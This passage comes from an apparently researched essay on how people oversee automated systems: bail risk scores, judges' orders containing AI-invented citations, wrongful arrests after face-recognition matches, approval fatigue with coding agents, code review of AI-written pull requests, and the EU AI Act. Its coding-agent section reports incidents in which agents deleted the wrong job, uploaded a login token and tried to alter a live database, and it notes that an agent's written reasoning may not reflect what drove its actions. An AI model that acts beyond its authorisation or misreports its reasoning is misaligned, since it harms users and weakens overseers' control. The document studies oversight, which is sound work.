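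The warnings changed people's risk estimates and confidence, but not their decisions about bail. People also got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Simpler language did not help, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were. The warnings clearly reduced reliance on COMPAS only when the researchers combined strong graphics with feedback and payment for correct answers, but the change was for the worse, because people became less willing to follow the advice when it was closer to the truth.

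The participants were not judges, and they were deciding on bail, while Loomis was about sentencing. A trained judge might make better use of a warning. But even with training and a warning, she could not tell which scores are wrong unless she had information about the defendant that the score lacks.

### Language models in judges' chambers

Judges and their staff have also begun to use language models for research and drafting, where errors are often much easier to find than errors in a risk score. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders containing such errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had allowed shareholders to continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers then pointed out that his opinion contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against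 diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that did not appear in the law.

That October, Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, released letters from both judges. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said that the documents had gone out before the usual review.

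A clerk with access to a legal database can check a quotation in minutes, so checking was feasible for both judges. But the person who should have checked did not, and Neals did not know that AI had been used in preparing the draft. The lawyers on the losing side had the time and a strong reason to look closely. Defendants have no comparable way to expose a wrong risk score, because nobody can look up whether they would have reoffended.

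A judge can also sign a draft containing AI errors without any special trust in machines. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial court's order that relied on cases that did not exist. One side's lawyer had prepared the order. The appeals court suspected that the lawyer's filings came from generative AI, but as far as the trial judge knew, he was relying on a lawyer's work. A busy court that routinely signs lawyers' drafts will let AI errors through along with other errors.

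A judge who adopts a model's draft may accept a different view of how to decide cases, and checking the draft's citations will not reveal this. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and was largely unaffected by whether the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges had been swayed by sympathy and paid less attention to precedent. Some people would prefer the model's approach.

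Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide the Dane County bail cases from the same facts the PSA uses. They told it to weigh the danger of jailing someone unnecessarily against the risks of release, and to explain each decision. It imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Newer models may do better, but a judge still cannot tell from such an explanation whether the person would have come back to court.

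## Detectives acting on a face-recognition search

Detectives who use face recognition to investigate a past crime usually have days or weeks to check a match, whereas an officer judging a live alert may have seconds. Unlike a judge with a risk score, detectives can also look for facts that settle whether the machine is right. If the suspect was buying groceries in another state at the time of a theft, a bank statement may prove it. But American police have arrested people on wrong matches without making such checks. Because the police had time to check, these arrests are a test of how far limited capacity explains deference to AI.

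### From a picture to a suspect

In a retrospective search, police submit a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software compares the face with a database of photographs and returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. British police can search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. An operator verifies any match and passes it to the investigating officer. Some American forces use Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of photographs taken from the internet, according to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*.

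As with live alerts, the software picks out lookalikes, but a retrospective search can return many of them at once. Suppose the software confuses one stranger in a million with the person in the picture. Searching a database of 16.5 million photographs would then return about 16 wrong candidates, and searching a billion would return about 1,000. If the culprit is in the smaller database and the operator cannot tell the 17 faces apart, she has about a 6% chance of choosing the right one. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more people who look like him.

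If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate the search returns is wrong. British police had to weigh false matches against missed culprits in 2024, after the National Physical Laboratory found that the national database's algorithm would return more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, a higher threshold reduced both false and successful matches. Police leaders told forces about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month, after feedback from officers.

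### Comparing strangers' faces

People recognise their friends even in poor pictures, which may lead them to overrate how well they can match strangers. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which Mike Burton, David White and Allan McNeill published in 2010, participants look at two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. Photographs of the same person were taken only minutes apart, with different cameras. Participants still got about 19% of the short version wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

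In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and three colleagues tested how well people judge candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. Participants saw a target face with eight faces that the software had selected from a large database of passport photographs, and had to decide whether any of the eight was the same person. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points, but still made many mistakes.

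The passport officers had evidently not become good at this task with practice, perhaps because they seldom learned of their mistakes. Hiring more officers would not have added the skill they lacked.

A reviewer may also accept a match on less resemblance when she knows that a person or computer has already made one. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labeled with a decision, supposedly made by a computer or another person, about whether the faces matched. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the response scale.

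But the labels did not make the volunteers any worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. They apparently paid as much attention to the faces as people who saw no labels, and changed only how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match. A reviewer who lowers her standard will accept more lookalikes, and a candidate list may consist almost entirely of lookalikes. Giving her more time might not help, since she was already looking carefully. The labels had the same influence whether they came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers trusted people less at this task. The Dutch experiments likewise found that people did not defer more to algorithmic advice than to human advice.

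In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock tested whether people can correct a very accurate system. In five experiments, participants compared pairs of faces after seeing the decision of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. Seeing its decisions made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often accepted its wrong ones, even when the researchers placed the errors on pairs that people judged correctly more than 89% of the time without help. Lack of skill therefore explains few of these missed errors.

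### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

A detective can look for other evidence that the suspect committed the crime instead of relying on comparing faces. Detroit police failed to do so before they arrested Robert Williams. Kashmir Hill, a reporter for The New York Times, described the case in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020).

In October 2018, a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. In March 2019, a state police examiner ran a blurred still from the shop's video through face-recognition software, which returned Williams's driving-licence photograph. The report sent to Detroit included a warning in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

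To confirm the match, the detectives put Williams's picture in a set of six and showed it to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor. She picked him out, but she had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the same video, so she was repeating the software's comparison. The police could have looked for other types of evidence, such as the location of his phone at the time or clothes like the thief's.

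Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, about ten months after the search, and kept him in custody for about 30 hours. When the detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and they could see that he was not the man in the picture. He later found a video he had posted on Instagram from his car at about the time of the theft. The detectives could have asked him at any time in those ten months where he had been during the theft.

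### Angela Lipps and the false identity card

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false identity cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the cards through Clearview AI. The software returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

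Even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the false card, not who had carried out the fraud. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later pointed out that a person using a false card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted pictures from the banks' security cameras, which they could have checked by asking.

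West Fargo's own detectives did not seek charges against Lipps, saying they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone for the incident in their city.

Someone in Fargo did compare Lipps with the woman in the video. Her public defender told KFGO, a local radio station, that police checked her appearance on Facebook and then stopped. PPC Land reported that a detective wrote in court documents that her facial features, body type and hairstyle appeared to match. But the detectives seem to have believed that the card pictured the thief. If it did, anyone the software selected was likely to resemble the woman in the video. Treating this second resemblance as fresh evidence is the mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

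The state's attorney's office then reviewed the case, and a judge signed an arrest warrant on 1 July, but neither caught the error. US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July, and she spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to Fargo. Gulf News reported that she was also held for unrelated probation violations during part of that time.

In Fargo, Lipps's lawyer found bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors told the detective about them on 12 December, and eleven days later the prosecutors, the detective and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges. Lipps left jail on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest.

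*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, in September 2026. Her lawyers say the police still have not formally cleared her. Prosecutors could bring the charges again if they find new evidence.

According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, the complaint alleges that Heck presented the match as a positive identification and never examined her travel or financial records. It also alleges that he ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the video did not have. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city and Heck deny that he misrepresented the match or failed to investigate further. They acknowledge that Fargo's police had no written policy or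 in-house training on face recognition. In December 2026, the city asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Did the detectives lack time?

A detective may have weeks before an arrest, but if she has dozens of open cases, the time she spends on each enquiry is taken from another investigation. She may also need a court order to see bank records. In the model of rational inattention, λ is high for such a detective, so she may act on a match that looks good enough, for the same reason that a reviewer with 700 files approves one unread.

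Some of the missing checks would have taken minutes, which weakens this defence. Detectives could have asked West Fargo which pictures it had searched, or asked Lipps where she was in April and May. She says a five-minute conversation with a detective led to her release, according to A&E Crime + Investigation. The police also put considerable work into acting on the matches. In Detroit they arranged a photo line-up, and in Fargo they prepared a case for prosecutors and obtained a nationwide warrant. They could have saved time by ruling out the wrong suspect first.

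West Fargo's decision not to seek charges suggests that detectives do not have to act on a match alone. But it is weak evidence that West Fargo's detectives checked more carefully, because they were investigating a different incident and doing nothing is less work than bringing a case. They also did not establish that Lipps was innocent.

Zibolski offered a different explanation, calling the case "a big training issue", according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). A detective who believes that a match identifies the culprit has no reason to look for an alibi, however much time she has. Similarly, the reviewer in the earlier example overrated the system's accuracy and so checked nothing.

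People also relied on checks they assumed others had made. The Fargo detectives overestimated what West Fargo had done, and prosecutors and a judge then considered a case built on that mistake. Suppose four reviewers each have a 50% chance of catching an error. If they work independently, they all miss it only one time in 16. If they all read the same account and tend to miss the same things, they all miss it half the time. Adding reviewers who rely on the same account takes more staff time but provides little extra protection unless someone brings in new evidence.

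It also took the police a long time to learn of the consequences of a mistake. According to Sottile, Zibolski told reporters that the county had no easy way to notify his department when someone arrested on its warrant was in custody. Lipps was in jail for months before the detective heard of the evidence in her favour.

Limited capacity explains part of what went wrong, since nobody can search billions of faces and few people can reliably compare the faces of strangers. But the detectives had the suspect's name and address, and limited capacity does not explain why they did not find out where she had been.

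These two cases cannot show how often detectives make this mistake. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre, counts at least 16 known wrongful arrests that followed a face-recognition match. A partial list from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Georgia includes arrests in Reno, Phoenix, New York and Orlando. The true number is probably higher, because suspects may not learn that police used the software. Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU said that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. But nobody counts the wrong candidates whom detectives ruled out after a phone call, so the known arrests cannot be used to work out how often checking works.

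### The inspection in England and Wales

Evidence about routine searches comes from a November 2026 report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) on how police forces in England and Wales and the National Crime Agency use retrospective face recognition. HMICFRS summarises its findings in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. Police make more than 300,000 search requests a year, up from about 250,000 in 2024, according to Biometric Update. Two forces each made more than 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000.

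British police are supposed to treat a match as intelligence that may guide an investigation, and to corroborate it before they act. The inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood this, but less experienced ones often did not. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's demographic bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

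Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches, so matches tend to go to officers who are less likely to know what to do with them. The passport officers remained poor at comparing faces despite using their system daily, but experience may help investigators in a different way, by teaching them that resemblance proves little even if they get no better at judging it. However, the inspection did not follow the same people over time, so investigators who understood the software's limits may simply have been more likely to stay in the job.

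The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database at the same time. A face-recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two thirds could not recall any face-recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users replied, and they may have known more or less than the rest. The survey also measured what users knew, and someone who misunderstands the law may still corroborate matches out of habit.

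If the results are roughly right, many users have a misunderstanding that a short course might correct but a lighter caseload would not. The trial of doctors in Pakistan is a reason for caution, since flawed advice still lowered their scores after 20 hours of training in judging language models. But a detective has a simpler lesson to learn, because she can follow a rule to find independent evidence every time without recognising which matches are wrong.

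Supervisors could discover whether investigators follow that rule by examining past cases. Forces must audit 1% of their face-recognition records, and LBC gives the following figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
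| Auditor could not access the national database | 2 |
| Sent no return or incomplete information | 22 |

Of the 43 territorial forces of England and Wales, only 12 showed they had done at least the minimum auditing. For a force with 25,000 searches a year, the minimum is 250 records, or about five a week. A shortage of auditors' time might explain some of the missing returns, but not why a force would appoint an auditor without giving them access to the database.

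The data protection regulator's audits of five forces also found weaker compliance in retrospective searches than in live face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations, including better guidance for investigators and mandatory training by December 2027 for the planned national system. Big Brother Watch argued that police should not keep using the current algorithm with so few safeguards. Training can teach investigators to look for more evidence, but it would not reduce the number of innocent people who appear on candidate lists.

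### What changed in Detroit

Detroit has tried to prevent wrongful arrests by changing what counts as corroboration. Its police already had a rule that a match could not be the only basis for an arrest, but the rule did not protect Porcha Woodruff. In 2023, the software linked her to a robbery and carjacking, and the victim then picked her out of a photo line-up, according to Fortune (2023). Police arrested her when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours. The match and the victim's identification formally counted as two pieces of evidence.

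A line-up is weak corroboration when face recognition has supplied the suspect, because the software selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time. If the police found the suspect some other way, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, so an identification would multiply the odds of guilt by eight. If the software supplied the suspect, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 60% of the time, and an identification would multiply the odds by only 1.3. If the suspect had a 1-in-17 chance of being the culprit before the line-up, an identification would raise that chance to about 33% in the first case and about 8% in the second.

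Under Williams's 2024 settlement with the city, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one. They also may not hold a line-up until they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The settlement requires training in the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

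The number of searches has since fallen sharply. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives these annual totals:

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The settlement probably contributed to the fall, although searches were already declining before 2024. Victoria Camille, a member of the board that oversees the police, welcomed the low number and said face recognition should be a last resort.

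Fewer searches should mean fewer wrongful arrests even if detectives check matches no better than before. In 2023, 100 searches led to at least one wrongful arrest. If the risk per search remained 1%, nine searches would have about a 91% chance of producing none. A year without a wrongful arrest would therefore be poor evidence that the corroboration rules work.

Detectives who use the software less may miss culprits whom a search would have found, or rely more on witnesses, who also make mistakes. A department that checked every match properly could keep the useful leads and avoid most of the wrongful arrests, but nobody can tell from the number of searches whether Detroit has achieved this.

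Fargo's temporary rules of March 2026 also restrict access to face recognition. Only the criminal investigation division may use it, a commander must approve each case beforehand, and detectives may not use another local force's system. A commander who approves a search beforehand can prevent a careless request but cannot check whether the resulting match is right. Zibolski expected that a supervisor might suggest further enquiries before a case went to prosecutors, which would be a check on the match.

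To measure whether checking has improved, a department would have to record what independent evidence detectives sought after each lead and how often that evidence ruled out the suspect. Only one of Detroit's nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, so at that rate the city will need several years to collect enough cases.

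## People approving the actions and code of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps instead of giving a single answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent asked to repair a website might read files, change code, run commands and test the result. Someone who uses an agent may have to make hundreds of small decisions in a day, many of which take effect as soon as she agrees, whereas a detective with a face-recognition match has one answer to check and days to check it.

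### What an approval request shows

Some of an agent's steps can do damage, so many agents pause before a risky one and show it to the user to approve or reject. When the AI company Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, its programming agent, Claude Code, required the user's approval by default for every file change and command.

A short approval request can still take work to check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was valid, so a user who saw it would have had to look up whose job it was. In other incidents, one agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster,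 and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

A judge sees one or two risk scores for each defendant, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's overseer has to follow its plan, the tools it selects, the instructions it passes to them and everything it produces, often faster than she can read. The agent may also write out its reasoning, but this gives her more to read and may not reflect what led to the action. The overseer is usually also the user, who set the task and wants it finished. Each approval request interrupts her own work, and rejecting one delays it further.

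### How often users approve

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as she receives more requests for approval. Anthropic's engineers wrote that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

A high approval rate, like a low override rate, does not prove deference, because most commands are probably routine. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, so they do not approve everything. But a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently. She can also judge a plan by what she wants, whereas judging a command may require technical knowledge she lacks.

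Many users have reduced the number of approval requests they get or stopped them. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users reach the higher rate at roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. It describes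 this pattern as a deliberate move from approving each action to monitoring the work.

Experienced users may watch more closely, but their higher interruption rate does not prove it. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by rejecting the request, while a user who has turned off approval requests can only interrupt the agent. Monitoring also fails if the user notices a deletion only after it has happened. And the experienced group contains only people who kept using the product, who may have trusted it more from the start.

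### One dangerous command among many

To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

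The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker that Anthropic offers in place of manual approval blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains few of the misses. If all the testers had been as alert as those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have gone through. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall either. Testers who approved requests without reading them would have reached the fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the beginning.

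The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on her own project, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Others may not have recognised the command as dangerous. Researchers could find out whether testers lacked knowledge or attention by showing them the same commands one at a time, with no other work to do, and asking which were safe. An independent replication would also be valuable, because Anthropic was making the case for its automatic checker.

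### Can oversight wear down the overseer?

A tired reviewer can recover after a break. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that prolonged use of AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. If so, what Zerilli and his colleagues call the capacity problem would worsen what they call the currency problem, because people who cannot keep up with an agent would hand it more of the work and lose practice.

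Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which they treat as initial evidence. They also cite a study that found that experienced developers took shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. The developers assumed that the agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

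Shen and Tamkin tested skill more directly in randomised experiments, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Using AI did not make them significantly faster on average, and it impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read code and find faults, which are skills a reviewer needs.

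But these experiments tested people who used AI to write or to learn, not people who had spent months approving an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues infer that long periods of oversight have a similar effect. This is plausible, since both leave people with less practice, but the lack of practice may hold back a beginner learning a library much sooner than it erodes the skill of a programmer who already knows it. A study could settle this by testing the same overseers, without AI, before they start using agents and again a year later.

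Mitchell and colleagues also infer what they call a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train language models on human feedback. If a tired overseer approves plans because they read smoothly, and the developer treats her approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later overseers would then have even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it, but only if approvals influence training. Developers could prevent it by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality.

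Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is running, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's experienced users have adapted in one sense, because they supervise agents differently from beginners, but the usage figures do not measure whether they also catch more errors.

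### Twice as many pull requests

Besides approving an agent's commands, someone has to check the code it writes. Programmers usually submit new code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review before they become part of the shared program. The reviewer can spend hours on it, far longer than a user has to answer an approval request, but may have many other pull requests waiting.

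*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer averaged 2.09 times their earlier level, and by then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the paper attributes a gain of about 1.5 times to AI.

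| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because more developers were also active, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. People commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310, an increase of only about 11% per reviewer. The number that no person reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99.

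He and colleagues found the same pattern in individual reviewers' records. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have approved the extra work without comment. But the company's target counted merged pull requests, not the quality of reviews, so reviewers had a reason to approve quickly even when they had time to spare. A reviewer may also approve without comment after reading the code carefully and finding nothing to criticise.

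There is little sign that reviewers were especially lenient towards AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. If reviewers had been more lenient towards AI-written code, one would expect fewer comments and faster merging.

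Evidence from open-source projects also suggests that reviewers are short of attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the others. About 80% of the pull requests without such traces still received a review, so counting reviews alone would have missed the change. A general shortage of attention would explain why comments fell on both kinds of code, although some of the apparently human code was probably AI-written too.

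Other studies disagree about how closely people review such code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI received no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than people's did, although agents' work was merged faster. The second study suggests that agents may receive narrower tasks. If so, faster approval doesn't necessarily mean careless approval.

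### Errors nobody has found yet

In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if hurried reviewers were letting more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged.

These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for. It is also possible that many of the human reviews the company dropped had prevented few serious errors.

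But developers revert a change only after finding an error and deciding to undo the change rather than repair it. Suppose 40 in every 1,000 merged pull requests used to contain a serious error, and developers found and reverted half of them. The revert rate would be 2%. If the number with errors doubled to 80 but developers found and reverted only a quarter, the revert rate would still be 2%, while undiscovered errors would have tripled from 20 to 60.

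People will notice errors that crash a program even if nobody reads the code, but a security hole, or code that will be hard to change later, may stay hidden for years unless a person or an automated reviewer finds it. Fewer people may be reading the code now. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

He and colleagues also estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether developers had used AI to clear a backlog of old faults or were repairing new ones, because they had no records linking each fix to the change that caused the fault. The company could find out more by having experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that nobody reviewed.

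### When more requests catch fewer dangers

An employer worried about missed errors might make an agent ask for approval more often. Under the review budget described earlier, extra cases reduced the share of errors the reviewer caught but did not make her worse at checking. If the extra requests also tire her, she can catch fewer errors in total.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. He labelled 83 of them as dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should not run at all. Software gave each action a risk score and referred those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The others ran automatically. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance that she catches a dangerous action when it reaches her:

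r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Here load is the number of requests so far, and C is the number she can handle before she tires. If C is 25, she catches every danger among the first 25 requests. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request. It is 60% at the 45th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

For each capacity, Turan looked for the share of referrals that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

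| Requests before she tires (C) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C at 25, referring 64% of the actions gives the reviewer 80 requests, and about 35 of the 83 dangers get through. Some of these never reach her because the software rates them as safe. If she sees all 125 actions, none are missed that way, but about 47 dangers get through because she is tired for much longer. Her average reliability is about 65% over 80 requests and 48% over 125.

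The extra requests do harm only because they come before dangerous ones and use up her attention. If she could review the riskiest actions first, the rest would not make her miss any more dangers. An agent's user usually can't do this, because the agent needs an answer to each request before it can go on to the next.

Turan modeled the reviewer rather than studying real people. He assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires, and he says the result follows directly from that assumption. The modeled reviewer also never recovers, although a real one could take a break. Turan chose the 125 actions to be difficult, and two thirds of them were dangerous, which would be very unusual in ordinary programming.

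Whether an action counts as a missed danger also depends on who labels it. Turan had a language model imitate three types of reviewer, and the cautious one rated 45 actions as safe while the pragmatic one rated 87. Real reviewers might disagree more or less than the imitations did, but an employer would still have to decide whose view of risk the software should follow.

The most important assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% later. If a reviewer like that were the only safeguard, sending her fewer requests could reduce the share of dangerous commands she missed by at most 12 percentage points, from about 95% to 83%.

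## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

Employers decide how many outputs a reviewer receives and how long she has for each, but the law can limit both. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that buys the software is a deployer.

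The oversight duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision as the reason. It also weakened a general training duty, so that providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough about it.

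### What a supervisor must be able to do

The main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the amended law, is that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build a measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties.

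| Provision | What it requires | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Supervisors can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice malfunctions | Mostly knowledge |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | Attitude |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Knowledge |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Authority |
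| 14(4)(e) | They can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | Speed, in part |
| 14(5) | Two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification | Staffing |
| 26(2) | The deployer chooses supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Knowledge and authority, possibly time |

Most of these provisions concern what supervisors know, what they believe or what their employer allows them to do. None limits how many cases a person may review or sets a minimum time for each.

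The stop button helps an overseer who can't keep up, because she can halt the whole system without examining every output. But Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their router and did not, partly because they had no clear guidance on when to do so. The clause requires a way to stop the system, but it doesn't require a rule for when to stop it or software that stops it automatically.

Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for choosing and supporting the supervisors. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that compliance teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is responsible for checking, but not how many files that person has to check each day.

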